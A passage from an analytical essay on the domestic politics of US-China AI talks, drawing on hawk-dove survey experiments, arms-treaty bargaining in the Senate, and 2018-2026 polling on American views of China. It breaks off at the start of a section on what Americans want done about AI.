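They surveyed a representative sample of 1,200 American citizens in April and May 2017. Everyone read about a fictional President Richards, in office in 2027, at a time of great tension with China. The survey randomly described him as a known hawk or a known dove, and as a Democrat or a Republican. It then described China's government and military power and a dispute in the Arctic. Half the respondents next read that the president had withdrawn troops and cancelled military exercises there, and the other half read that he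 had left policy unchanged.

Compared with leaving things alone, conciliation raised disapproval by 35 percentage points for a dovish president and by 12 points for a hawkish one, a 23-point advantage for the hawk. If about 300 people were randomly assigned to each combination of reputation and policy, the margin of error on that gap is roughly 11 points either way. The hawk therefore very likely has an advantage, though its size is uncertain.

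Mattes and Weeks then told some respondents that China had responded with friendship and others that it had taken advantage of the United States, and asked about approval again.

| China's reaction | Dovish president | Hawkish president |
|---|---|---|
| Takes advantage | Loses support, significantly more than the hawk | Loses support |
| Responds with friendship | Still loses support | Gains support |

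The only president in the experiment who became more popular by conciliating was the hawk whose offer succeeded. The dove lost popularity even when the offer succeeded. It is therefore not irrational for an official to expect no reward for successful AI talks, at least if voters see the official as a dove.

Hawks had this advantage for two reasons. Respondents were more confident that conciliation served the national interest when a hawk proposed it, which is the inference Cukierman and Tommasi describe. They also came to see the conciliatory hawk as a moderate, which helps in elections because it places the hawk closer to the typical voter. A dove who conciliates confirms voters' suspicion that doves are too conciliatory.

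Withdrawing troops unilaterally is a much larger concession than agreeing to talk about AI accidents, so the figures of 35 and 12 points probably overstate the political damage from an AI dialogue. But Mattes and Weeks ran their survey before most of the hardening of opinion on China in Congress, and the same concession might do more damage today. Respondents also read a neutral description of the president's reputation and heard from no opponent. In a real campaign, rivals attack the reputation itself, as Biden's team attacked Trump's in 2020, and a hawk keeps the advantage only as long as voters believe the reputation.

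### What doves pay in Congress

The saying that only Nixon could go to China cannot be literally true, because Democratic presidents known as doves have signed arms treaties too. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz therefore ask what a dove must give up to make a deal. They write that Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat whom Nixon beat in 1968, could still have gone to China if he had won, "but his ticket would have been more expensive".

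Their model concerns legislators rather than voters. A president signs a treaty to cut arms, and the senator with the deciding vote does not know whether the adversary will keep its word. The president knows, as does a defence specialist in Congress whose endorsement other members follow. If the president is a moderate hawk, who would sign only if the deal were safe, the signature alone is enough to convince the senator. The senator learns nothing from the signature of a committed dove, who would want to cut arms even if the adversary cheated.

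That president needs the specialist's endorsement, and specialists tend to be more hawkish than their colleagues. They can demand something in return, usually more military spending in areas that the treaty doesn't cover. The endorsement still persuades other legislators, because the specialist would demand more to endorse an unsafe treaty than a safe one, and they can see what concessions the president made.

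Kreps and colleagues compare two pairs of nuclear agreements with Moscow. Each pair has one Republican and one Democratic president.

| Agreement | President | Main concessions at home | Result in the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Nixon, Republican | A new submarine and a bomber that he wanted anyway | 88 to 2 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter, Democrat | Growth in defence spending of about 4 per cent instead of 3 | Carter withdrew it |
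| SORT, 2002 | George W. Bush, Republican | Very little | No votes against |
| New START, 2010 | Obama, Democrat | $85 billion over ten years for nuclear modernisation | 71 to 26 |

Carter's case shows the bargaining most clearly. Sam Nunn, a conservative Democrat from Georgia trusted by colleagues on military matters, said he would support SALT II only if the defence budget rose substantially. He and two colleagues asked for real growth of at least 4 to 5 per cent. Carter publicly resisted in July 1979 but announced an increase of around 4 per cent in December. Ratification still seemed possible until the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month.

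Obama first sought the support of Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican with a long record of opposing arms control. Administration officials had at least 30 exchanges with him, and Obama added $4.1 billion to an initial offer of $80 billion for modernisation. Kyl withdrew his support anyway. The administration kept its funding offer and won over another Republican, Bob Corker of Tennessee. Michael McFaul, who worked on Obama's National Security Council, told the researchers that Bush could have said "trust us" but that legislators did not trust Obama to have got the best deal.

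Comparing four treaties cannot isolate the effect of a president's reputation, because other conditions also differed. Between SORT and New START, Russia invaded Georgia and Democrats and Republicans moved further apart, and New START had a new inspection system for senators to scrutinize. Of the 15 nuclear and conventional arms treaties since 1945 that Kreps and colleagues list, the Senate approved all nine that Republicans signed and four of the six that Democrats signed, but the difference in rates is not statistically significant. The evidence that dovish presidents must concede more to win approval comes from their bargaining with senators.

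An AI dialogue needs no Senate vote. Kreps and colleagues expect polarisation to push Democratic presidents towards executive agreements because these also avoid one. A Democratic president who wanted more than talks would still need hawks in Congress for money or legislation, and tighter export controls on chips would be a natural concession to offer them. The Biden administration imposed strict controls in October 2022 and opened a quiet channel to Beijing in May 2023. Officials wanted the controls for their own sake, as Nixon wanted his submarines, although the order of events makes them look like a concession made in advance.

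### Whether the other side believes a hawk

A deal also needs a willing partner, and a reputation that reassures Americans may worry the other government. In April and May 2021, two groups of American adults judged a foreign leader's offer. They read a scenario set in 2027 in which a Russian president, known as either a hawk or a dove, was closing military bases in the Arctic. They then said whether the United States should close some of its own.

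The United States was the stronger power in the Arctic for the group of 2,186 people and the weaker one for the group of 2,389. The size of the Russian gesture also varied.

| Balance in the Arctic | Bases Russia closes | Average support for closing US bases | Extra support if the Russian leader is a dove |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stronger | 1 of 7 | 37% | 16 points |
| US stronger | 5 of 7 | 45% | 12 points |
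| US weaker | 1 of 9 | 18% | Under 3 points, not significant |
| US weaker | 7 of 9 | 44% | 6 points |

After a small gesture, respondents in both groups were 31 points more likely to think the dove sincerely wanted peace than to think the hawk did. Larger gestures increased support for closing American bases but did not significantly narrow the gap between hawks and doves. When the United States would have stayed weaker, hardly anyone wanted to reciprocate, and the Russian leader's reputation made no clear difference.

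If Chinese audiences reason in the same way, a hawkish American president starts AI talks with a disadvantage abroad that partly offsets the advantage at home. That assumption is quite uncertain, because the respondents were Americans judging a fictional Russian, and Chinese officials have far more information than a leader's general reputation. Both governments may also see themselves as the weaker side in some aspect of AI, and respondents were least willing to respond to a small gesture when they saw their own side as weaker.

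A dove can have another advantage. Joe Clare argues in *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation* that an adversary will concede more to a dove who faces a hawkish opposition, in order to keep the dove in office. On this reasoning, Beijing might offer a Democratic president better terms on AI because it feared a Republican successor. The domestic criticism that makes talks politically risky for a dove would then also help the dove get better terms.

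*To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien, 2025) argues that whether a hawk or a dove is better placed to end a rivalry depends on elections. A leader whom voters can remove must persuade them, and hawks are more persuasive. Public trust matters much less when voters lack that power, so a dove can act on a real wish for compromise. Goldfien expects foreign governments to recognize this and to prefer hawks as partners in democracies, because they can deliver an agreement, and doves in autocracies, because they are willing to make one. Mao told Nixon that he "preferred rightists" because the right could do what the left only talked about.

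Goldfien tests the argument on two pairs of leaders, Ronald Reagan with Mikhail Gorbachev and Begin with Anwar Sadat of Egypt. In both, a hawk from a democracy made peace with a dove from an autocracy. The rivalries differed in most other respects. For example, Egypt and Israel shared a border and disputed the Sinai, while the United States and the Soviet Union had no common border or territorial dispute. Goldfien finds that Reagan and Begin needed their hawkish reputations to win support at home. Gorbachev and Sadat could make bold moves because they did not risk losing an election, and their dovishness made them attractive partners.

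Both cases succeeded, so they show how such a pairing can work but not how often it fails. Scholars also disagree about who counts as a hawk. Goldfien classifies Sadat as a dove, but Cukierman and Tommasi named him in 1995 as a hawk who made peace, partly because he had led a relatively effective war against Israel. If scholars can classify the same leader either way after the event, the theory risks explaining every outcome. The 2017 experiment avoids this problem because respondents read about the president's reputation before they learned what he did.

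Xi Jinping faces no competitive election, but few American officials would describe him as a dove. Talks between him and Trump therefore lack the hawk-dove pairing that Goldfien considers most promising.

### Why Trump could do it

In 2018, while Trump was preparing to meet the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un, Mattes and Weeks suggested that his hawkish image would give him more political protection at home than a dove such as Barack Obama or Bernie Sanders would have. In a companion article, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz doubted that Trump could count on any such advantage.

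In April 2026 Bessent criticised Sanders's panel, and in May he announced Trump's own AI talks with Beijing. This fits the view that hawks have an advantage, but Sanders and Trump differ in much more than their reputations. Trump has the authority to negotiate as president, which a senator lacks, and Bessent works for him. At least three explanations fit: Trump's reputation as a hawk, the loyalty of his party, and the constitutional bar on a third term.

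**Reputation.** Voters who remember Trump's campaigns against China and his first-term tariffs may assume that he would not talk to Beijing about AI unless it served American interests. The chip sales he has since allowed and his pursuit of better relations weaken that inference. In the worked example above, suppose that voters now place him at 0 rather than +2. His proposal of −3 then lies 1.5 points from what the deciding voter wants instead of 0.5. He still wins, but he has lost much of his advantage. Kreps and colleagues point out that if leaders regularly act against type, labels such as "hawk" stop meaning anything.

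Many Republican voters may support AI talks out of loyalty to Trump, whatever they think of his record on China, and Republican politicians may go along for fear of trouble in a primary. Votes in Congress cannot show whether legislators are acting from loyalty or from trust in that record. In the model by Kreps and colleagues, a legislator who opposes a president out of partisanship behaves exactly like a more hawkish legislator with no partisan motive. Mattes and Weeks separated the effects of reputation and party by randomly assigning both. But the president in their study was fictional, with no past voters and no power to endorse a primary opponent, so the experiment provides little evidence about loyalty to a particular leader.

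Trump may not need the votes, because he is barred from a third term. Goldfien applies his argument to the difference between democracies and autocracies, but it can be stretched to cover this case. If elections make a hawk's credibility valuable, a president who can't run again has less use for it. The bar isn't necessary for conciliation, though, since Nixon went to China about nine months before he stood for re-election and Trump met Kim in his first term. Nor does it free only hawks. Obama announced the restoration of relations with Cuba in December 2014, six weeks after the last midterm elections of his presidency. Trump also agreed to the talks less than six months before midterm elections in which his party had seats to lose, which is some evidence against the idea that freedom from elections explains everything.

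These explanations differ in what they predict about voters and about other politicians.

| Evidence | Reputation | Party loyalty | Third-term bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who accepts the talks because Trump backs them | Voters in both parties | Mainly Republicans | Perhaps nobody; he can bear the loss |
| A dovish Republican president, equally popular in the party | Loses more support | Has the same freedom | Has the same freedom in a second term |
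| A hawkish Democratic president | Keeps much of the advantage | Loses Republican support | Is free only in a second term |
| Trump's support as he makes more deals with China | Falls as the reputation fades | Holds among Republicans | May fall without changing policy |

A survey experiment could test the first three rows. Respondents would read one of eight versions of a story about the same AI safety agreement with China, signed by a fictional president whose reputation, party and eligibility for re-election varied at random. Asking whether they approved would measure the effects of reputation and party. It would reveal little about the bar on a third term, which works mainly through the president's own calculations, so it would be better to study what presidents did in their first and second terms. Measuring personal loyalty to Trump would require versions that named him, but responses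 to those would also reflect everything else people think about him.

Polls of the same people before and after the May agreement would also help. If only Republicans became more favourable to AI talks, loyalty would be the better explanation. If support rose among independents and Democrats who regard Trump as tough on China, that would point to his reputation. If approval of his China policy fell and he continued anyway, the bar on a third term would seem more important, although he might also persist because he believes in the policy.

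The Republicans who run for president in 2028 will provide a harder test of this view, because they will need votes and none of them will have Trump's hold on the party. If only candidates with long hawkish records can defend the AI talks in a primary, their reputations will have protected them. If candidates with and without such records can defend the talks only while Trump endorses the talks, his freedom to cooperate will have come from the party's loyalty to him, and his successor may not have the same freedom.

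## The view that electoral fear explains little

China hawks and some analysts of US-China relations doubt that fear of voters explains much, for unrelated reasons. The hawks say that officials are tough because they have judged Beijing's actions dangerous. The analysts say that few Americans vote on China, so officials have more freedom to act than they think, and that AI talks face other obstacles.

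### The hawks' case

Hawks most often begin their case with Chinese theft of technology. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, has said that China is willing to "buy what they can, and steal what they cannot" (South China Morning Post). In April 2026 he cited a $2.5 billion chip-smuggling case that the Justice Department had announced the month before (House Select Committee on China, *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement*, 2026).

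Hawks also object to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a rival's model. Ro Khanna, the committee's senior Democrat, pressed witnesses on it at the same hearing, according to *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses* (2026). In September the FBI and the National Security Agency accused Chinese laboratories of systematic distillation, probably with their government's knowledge. China's commerce ministry called the practice standard industry behaviour, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026).

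Hawks also point to what China's armed forces could do with the technology. Moolenaar told the April hearing that AI is "already changing how we fight wars", according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. Senator Jim Banks said in June that the leading nation in AI would "command the high ground in military power", Quaggin reported. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, gave hawks an example in September when it said that users from China's armed forces and defence firms had entered weapons plans into Claude.

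They also complain that Beijing breaks its word. When NPR asked Moolenaar during Trump's May summit what a good outcome would be, he said that trust comes from "measuring how they did on previous agreements" (Inskeep (2026), in *A look at Trump's goals for his summit in China*). Moolenaar has also accused Beijing of breaking its promises on Hong Kong, according to Kharon, and others cite the commitments China made when it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001.

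Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, applies this reasoning to AI talks. His *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written ahead of the same summit, describes the only official AI dialogue the two governments had held, in 2024. He writes that the Americans sent technical experts to discuss the greatest shared risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls. He concludes that Beijing treats safety talks as a way to get American technology. He also thinks China lacks the experience that made arms control possible between Washington and Moscow, which signed their first agreements nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

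McGuire would still accept a dialogue confined to safety if Washington also closed the loopholes in its export controls. He estimates that tighter controls could extend the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. Beijing would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it.

Some evidence points against that prediction. China has long resisted negotiating in areas where it thinks it is behind, according to *Deep mutual distrust*, and an adviser to its government said that Beijing may have stopped linking AI talks to chip supplies because Chinese models have improved. If so, a narrower gap makes talks easier. McGuire himself says that Chinese strategists see arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages, which also suggests that a weaker China would be more suspicious of an American offer.

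### Attack as accountability

Hawks argue that if the threat from China is real, attacking officials who make concessions to it is part of an opponent's job. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, warned before the Beijing summit that both leaders had "short-term incentives to project success" (*Trump–Xi Summit Handshakes Will Not Erase the China Challenge*, 2026). On this reasoning, political incentives push a president towards a weak deal that looks like a success, and criticism at home counters that pressure.

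Democrats make a similar argument about money. A report on the Senate Banking Committee's website, apparently by its Democrats, said that Trump's trip to China had "brushed aside" security warnings to enrich billionaire allies. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, Elizabeth Warren said that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, "should be nowhere near the negotiating table". She wanted Congress to set AI export policy by law. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said "Trump is handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race", according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). A White House spokesman replied that the same Democrats had "twiddled their thumbs" while Biden let critical technologies go abroad.

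Attacks can improve deals only if they depend on what is in the deal. A president whose critics condemn chip sales but accept a hotline for AI accidents has a reason to drop the sales and keep the hotline. If critics attack every contact with Beijing equally, better terms don't reduce the criticism, and the safest course is to avoid contact. Schumer's attack was aimed at a specific policy, which he named and backed three bipartisan bills to change. The attacks on Bernie Sanders's panel in April were mostly not about policy terms, since they concerned whom he had invited, and a panel of scientists had no American concessions to offer.

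It is hard to establish whether such attacks stop bad deals. The Republican senators Tom Cotton, Pete Ricketts and Mike Rounds tried and failed to prevent the Trump administration from allowing advanced chip sales to China. Opposition from the White House and House leaders also kept the GAIN AI Act out of the defence bill for fiscal 2026. The act would have made chipmakers fill American orders before selling to countries of concern. Hawks can reply that the attacks have deterred presidents from proposing other bad deals. That may be true, but it is as hard to check as the claim that fear has suppressed good proposals.

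### Few votes turn on China

Before the 2026 campaign was fully under way, The Asia Group expected China to be a "visible – but tertiary" influence on opinion in the midterms. It thought candidates would raise China mainly in connection with local economic concerns such as farm sales, factories, fentanyl and consumer prices. It expected the cost of living to dominate in most swing districts.

Where China matters locally, candidates do not always have an incentive to be tough. China stopped buying American soybeans in retaliation for Trump's tariffs, which hurt farmers in Iowa, the second-largest producer. A candidate in Iowa can promise to stand up to Beijing, but many farmers also want Beijing to buy their soybeans. In Michigan, the dispute was over a battery factory that the Chinese firm Gotion had planned to build. Voters with strong views on soybeans or Gotion may have none on whether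 officials should share information about AI accidents.

The low-salience argument is that most voters may never hear about an official's proposal for AI talks with China, and few may weigh it against inflation or health care. If so, polls on whether voters would punish the proposal matter less, because voters can dislike a policy and still base their vote on something else.

The Asia Group was making a forecast about China policy in general. It also acknowledged that events such as summits could move voters "on the margins", and small shifts can decide a close race.

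### Obstacles that have nothing to do with voters

Analysts who play down the role of voters most often attribute the slow progress of official talks to distrust between the governments. After the May agreement to restart AI talks, American officials hoped for a dedicated round before Xi's visit in September. After many delays, the two sides instead added AI to a meeting on trade and other issues. *Deep mutual distrust* blames accusations from both sides. Washington accused Chinese laboratories of distillation, while Chen Yixin, China's intelligence chief, warned that "certain countries" could use American models to mass-produce cyber weapons. American officials allege that China sends spies even to Track II talks.

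Some of the trouble is more mundane. Several Chinese agencies oversee AI, so Americans struggle to work out whom to negotiate with. Seth Center, who led the American team in the 2024 dialogue, says that China's "scripted" diplomacy "does not work for a novel and fluid issue like AI". *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) attributes the failure in 2024 partly to who was on the delegations, and recommends that each government pair senior officials with technical experts.

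Both governments also want to win the AI race. Trump has repeatedly said that whichever nation leads in AI "wins", and he rejected a call from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development worldwide. A president who believes this has a reason to refuse limits whether or not he faces another election. Companies have also encouraged the idea of a race, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that American technology firms began doing so around 2018 to fend off regulation. But toughness on China doesn't always serve these companies' interests, and in 2026 industry groups representing many of the largest firms lobbied hard against tighter chip controls.

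The last obstacle is verifying that each side is keeping an agreement. McGuire says that any agreement limiting China's AI "would be impossible to verify" under present conditions. He doesn't explain why, and he later predicts that if China were further behind, it would comply for fear that superior American models would detect violations, which implies that verification is difficult but possible. MacCarthy and Schonander avoid most of the problem by proposing a modest exchange of technical practices, which sets no limits that either side could secretly break.

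Distrust and poor verification make talks likely to fail once governments try them, but fear of being attacked as soft on China still affects whether anyone in Washington proposes them. Officials who expect talks to fail also have less reason to take political risks for them.

Pessimists about the September summit were partly wrong. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai doubted that it would produce concrete steps such as a joint working group. Within a week, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Distrust had delayed the talks but did not prevent an agreement to hold them.

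Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University thought a formal agreement might be "near impossible", but said the US and Chinese leaders needed only to "create political space" by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries (ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026)). Her remark suggests that even someone who emphasises distrust sees a domestic problem too.

### Telling belief from calculation

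A sincere hawk and a politician who only wants to look like one will usually vote the same way. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 to approve a bill to track exported chips. The result is almost no evidence of why each member supported it.

A vote for tougher controls reveals little about a member's motives, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a researcher thinks a member is equally likely to be a sincere hawk or a vote-seeker, and that 95 per cent of sincere hawks and 90 per cent of vote-seekers would support the bill. A yes vote raises the chance that the member is sincere only from 50 to 51 per cent. Now suppose the member announces retirement and keeps campaigning for tougher controls, which 80 per cent of sincere hawks would do but only 30 per cent of vote-seekers. The chance that the member is sincere rises to about 74 per cent. Useful evidence has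 to come from situations where the two kinds of politician would behave differently.

The Senate is useful for comparison because most of its members were not up for election in 2026. A researcher could compare how senators of the same party responded to the May summit, separating those on the ballot in November from the rest. If their hawkishness is sincere, both groups should respond alike. The researcher should compare the positions senators took, not the number of statements they made, because candidates talk more about everything in an election year. The researcher would also have to decide in advance which position the electoral incentive favoured, because Trump's voters tend to favour a tougher China policy, but a Republican facing a primary also had reason not to criticise Trump.

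Two events close to the midterms suggest that elections don't silence everyone. The White House announced its AI dialogue less than six weeks before the vote. Around the same time, Maria Cantwell and 16 other senators urged Trump to negotiate an AI agreement with Xi, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. But Trump was not on the ballot, and the senators were asking a Republican president to take most of the risk.

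The Asia Group also found that none of the Select Committee's members was defending a toss-up seat, and that only two members from toss-up districts had been lead sponsors of China legislation in 2025. If members sponsored these bills mainly to win close races, more of the bills should have come from those districts. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because forecasters typically rate only a dozen or two House seats as toss-ups. Two sponsors from so few seats might be a share not far below the 19 per cent of all House members who led a China bill in the first half of that year. Members in safe seats can also have ambitions for higher office. Ashley Hinson of Iowa, who sat on the Select Committee, ran for the Senate and campaigned prominently on competition with China.

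By the time The Asia Group wrote, 23 House Republicans had announced that they were leaving, enough to compare each member's positions on China before and after the announcement. A member who had been tough only to win votes should soften or lose interest, and one who had been afraid to propose talks might begin to do so. Nobody appears to have published this comparison. It would need to exclude members seeking another office and account for those who retire because they have lost interest in politics altogether.

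People who never face voters provide a rougher check. McGuire works at a think tank, as does David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who defended export controls before the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 (Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*). Fear of losing a seat can't explain their views. But experts may still want a post in the next administration, and a career in China policy probably attracts people who already think China is dangerous.

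Trump's pursuit of better relations with Beijing made it awkward for Republicans to be tough on China. Cotton, who was seeking re-election in a safe seat, kept pressing for tougher policy, and in July 2026 he wrote to Trump's commerce secretary asking for tighter export controls, according to Prokerala's *US senator warns against Chinese AI models*. Moolenaar was more careful when NPR asked whether Trump agreed with him about chip sales. He said it was "a matter of degree" and repeated his view that China should not get the best American technology. In September John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, rejected Schumer's suggestion that Trump would sell out American interests, but did not address Schumer's three bills individually (IANS's *US* (2026)).

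The simplest reading is that Cotton and Moolenaar believe what they say about chips, and that party loyalty affects how openly they criticise Trump. Three politicians are too few to generalise from. Democrats can't be tested in the same way until a Democratic president relaxes chip controls or signs an AI agreement with Beijing.

Even good tests can't separate the two motives completely, because elections also decide who gets into Congress. If primary voters prefer candidates who already distrust Beijing, Congress will fill with sincere hawks who have never changed position out of fear. Every member would pass the retirement test, but electoral pressure would still have shaped what Congress does.

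### When the fear is mistaken

Those who think fear silences officials argue that it can do so even when voters care little about China, because officials act on the harm they expect from attacks, even if they overestimate it. The Asia Group ranks China as a tertiary issue, but it also reports that Republicans and Democrats in Congress see electoral benefits in hawkish proposals.

Such a mistake could last for years because no one can discover it while members stay silent. Suppose a member thinks that supporting AI talks would lose them three percentage points of the vote, when it would really lose them a tenth of a point. The member stays quiet and wins, which may seem to confirm that caution was wise, but they haven't learned how voters would have reacted. If a colleague speaks up and loses, members will remember the loss as a warning, even if the economy decided the race.

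Someone could use this reply to dismiss any evidence that voters don't care, but it can be tested. A researcher could give a randomly chosen half of congressional offices reliable polling from their own districts on AI talks, including how much the issue affects people's votes, and then compare what the members in each half say and sponsor. If the polling showed little electoral risk, members who had kept quiet out of mistaken fear should become more willing to support talks, while those who think Beijing would cheat should not change their positions.

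## Whether voters punish cooperation with China on AI

Officials who fear looking soft on China assume that enough voters dislike cooperation with Beijing, and that enough of those voters would change their vote over it. Sceptics mostly dispute the second assumption. Recent polls weaken both. Dislike of China is still widespread, but it has eased since 2024, and a majority of Americans now prefer cooperation to containment. Americans also care much more about the cost of living than about China.

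### Opinion of China since 2018

In March 2026, 71 per cent of American adults had an unfavourable opinion of China and 27 per cent a favourable one, according to a survey of 3,507 people by the non-partisan Pew Research Center (Silver and Clancy 2026, *Americans' views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years*). The unfavourable share was 83 per cent in 2023 and 77 per cent in 2025.

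Other pollsters have recorded the same trend. Gallup, which has asked about China since 1979, found that 61 per cent of Americans viewed the country unfavourably in February 2026, down from 84 per cent three years earlier. The Chicago Council, a foreign-policy think tank, asks people to rate China from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive). It also asks whether the United States should pursue friendly cooperation and engagement with China or actively limit the growth of its power. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura 2026) reports the latest answers, from July 2026, and *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* (Chicago Council on Global Affairs 2025) reports those for 2025. That year, the Council asked about cooperation in a July survey of 2,148 adults, funded by the Crown family and the Korea Foundation, and asked for the ratings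 in a separate October survey of 1,016.

| Measure | Most hostile year | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable opinion (Pew) | 14% (2023) | 21% | 27% |
| Favourable opinion (Gallup) | 15% (2023) | 29% | 34% |
| China is an enemy (Pew) | 42% (2024) | 33% | 28% |
| Average rating out of 100 (Chicago Council) | Mid-20s (2024) | 35 | 39 |
| Prefer cooperation to limiting China's power (Chicago Council) | 40% (2024) | 53% | 57% |

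People who strongly dislike China are probably the most likely to base their vote on it, and their number has not fallen as steadily. The share with a "very unfavourable" opinion fell 10 points to 33 per cent in Pew's 2025 survey, according to Radio Free Asia's *Americans dislike China slightly less, survey finds* (2025). Gallup recorded a steeper drop, from 40 per cent in 2024 to 24 per cent in 2025, but the figure was still 24 per cent in 2026. Between 2025 and 2026, Gallup's "mostly unfavourable" group shrank from 43 to 37 per cent, so the recent warming seems to have come from people who disliked China only mildly.

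Answers about the threat from China also depend heavily on how the question is worded. When Pew asked an open-ended question about which country posed the greatest threat to the United States, half of respondents named China in 2023 and 42 per cent did in 2025, as The Asia Group notes. But most people choose "competitor" when Pew asks whether China is a partner, a competitor or an enemy. In January 2026, 60 per cent of 8,512 adults did so, while 28 per cent chose enemy and 10 per cent chose partner (Pew Research Center (2026)). Someone can call China both the greatest threat and a competitor without contradiction, and may well accept talks with a competitor.

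Officials can't count on Americans' warmer view of China lasting. In Gallup's polls, favourable opinion of the country fell from 72 per cent to 34 per cent between early March and August 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre. It didn't reach 50 per cent again until 2017, and it dropped from 53 per cent in 2018 to 20 per cent in 2021. A member of Congress who defends AI talks with China may have to justify that position to voters after opinion has worsened.

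Comparing Pew's figures over time also requires care, because Pew moved this question from telephone to online surveys. In spring 2020 it used both, and 66 per cent of respondents gave an unfavourable opinion of China by telephone, against 79 per cent online. Part of the rise in hostility in Pew's data between 2018 and 2021 is therefore due to the change in method, though Gallup's series shows that opinion of China really did fall sharply.

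### Differences by party and age

Republicans are much more hostile to China than Democrats, and older Republicans are the most hostile of all. Silver and Clancy give the breakdown for January 2026:

| Group, including people who lean towards the party | Enemy | Competitor | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans aged 50 and over | 55% | 41% | 2% |
| Republicans aged 18 to 49 | 32% | 57% | 10% |
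| Democrats aged 50 and over | 18% | 71% | 9% |
| Democrats aged 18 to 49 | 10% | 73% | 15% |

Younger Americans are also more likely to support cooperation with China. In 2025, 59 per cent of Generation Z and 58 per cent of Millennials favoured cooperation and engagement, against 48 per cent of both Generation X and Baby Boomers, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Gen Z Isn’t Concerned About China*. A poll by the conservative Manhattan Institute found a wider gap among Republicans. Of those under 50, 45 per cent saw China as a power to cooperate with and 24 per cent as an adversary, while among those over 65 the figures were 18 and 67 per cent. Responsible Statecraft's *China hawks are losing the public opinion battle* (2026) cites this poll as evidence that attitudes towards China will keep warming. The magazine campaigns against hawkish policy, but the age gap appears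 in Pew's data too. Young people may still change their minds as they get older.

Pew, Gallup and the Chicago Council interview adults, many of whom don't vote. Older people vote at higher rates, especially in primaries, so the voters who choose Republican nominees are probably more hostile to China than these polls suggest.

Democrats' support for engagement rose first, from 47 per cent in 2024 to 66 per cent in 2025. The Chicago Council suggested that some were reacting against Trump, who had raised tariffs on Chinese goods. But their support stayed high after Trump sought better relations with China, so opposition to him does not seem to be the whole explanation. In July 2026, two months after his visit to Beijing, 72 per cent of liberal Democrats and 64 per cent of moderate or conservative ones favoured engagement. Dislike of the tariffs may still be part of the reason, since 76 per cent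 of Americans believed that those on Chinese goods had made living costs worse.

Republican opinion seems to have shifted more in the past year. Kafura separates the 61 per cent of Republicans who identify with Trump's Make America Great Again (MAGA) movement from the rest. Among MAGA Republicans, 63 per cent want to limit China's power, and 57 per cent of other Republicans prefer engagement. Weighting the two groups by size implies that up to about 45 per cent of all Republicans now favour engagement, compared with 33 per cent in July 2025.

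This is some evidence that Trump's diplomacy made cooperation more acceptable in his party. But most of his strongest supporters still disagree with the policy, which counts against the theory that loyalty to him explains the shift. Support among them may have grown since 2025, though, without reaching a majority.

Trump's support for a deal probably can't persuade many Democrats. In March 2026 only 11 per cent of them had confidence in him to make good decisions about China, compared with 71 per cent of Republicans.

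### What changes when a question allows conditions

Most Americans prefer a mix of cooperating with China and limiting its power, which polls miss when they offer only one or the other. In 2024, when opinion of China was close to its worst, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2024) offered a third option of cooperating when appropriate and limiting China when appropriate. Fifty-five per cent of Americans chose it, including 52 per cent of Republicans. When the only choices were engagement and limits, 28 per cent of Republicans had picked engagement.

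The words "when appropriate" make this option easy to accept, so the result overstates agreement on any particular policy. But it suggests that combining strict chip controls with AI safety talks is close to what many Republicans say they want, though a candidate who proposes only the talks is more exposed to attack.

The Council's July 2025 survey supports this reading. It found that 68 per cent of Americans favoured prohibiting American companies from selling sensitive high-tech products to China, including 83 per cent of Republicans and 56 per cent of Democrats. The Democratic figure had been 78 per cent a year earlier. Fifty-eight per cent of Americans rated maintaining the country's lead in technology a "very important" goal, while 43 per cent gave that rating to working with China on common concerns, including 23 per cent of Republicans and 66 per cent of Democrats.

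Reciprocity seems to matter most to Republicans. In the same survey, 67 per cent of them wanted higher tariffs on Chinese goods, yet 63 per cent would support lower tariffs if China agreed to reduce the trade imbalance. Some Republicans who reject a one-sided concession would evidently accept it as part of a deal. However, a trade deal offers Americans something visible in return, which an agreement to share information about AI accidents may not.

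In *Americans Want to Outperform China, Not Fight It*, a memo published by the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sagatelova and Guha (2026) draw a similar conclusion from the think tank's polling. They write that voters want the United States to work with China where interests align, provided that the US prevails on its core interests and gets concrete benefits such as jobs.

Poll sponsors can also present similar opinions in different ways. American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank that wants tighter controls on chip exports, surveyed 1,000 Americans with YouGov in May 2026 and reported that they see China as "a rival or adversary". In another 2026 poll, by NPR, the Chicago Council and Ipsos, 37 per cent called China a rival, 21 per cent an adversary and 18 per cent a partner. A sponsor could accurately report that 58 per cent see China as a rival or adversary, or that only 21 per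 cent see it as an adversary.

### What Americans want done about AI

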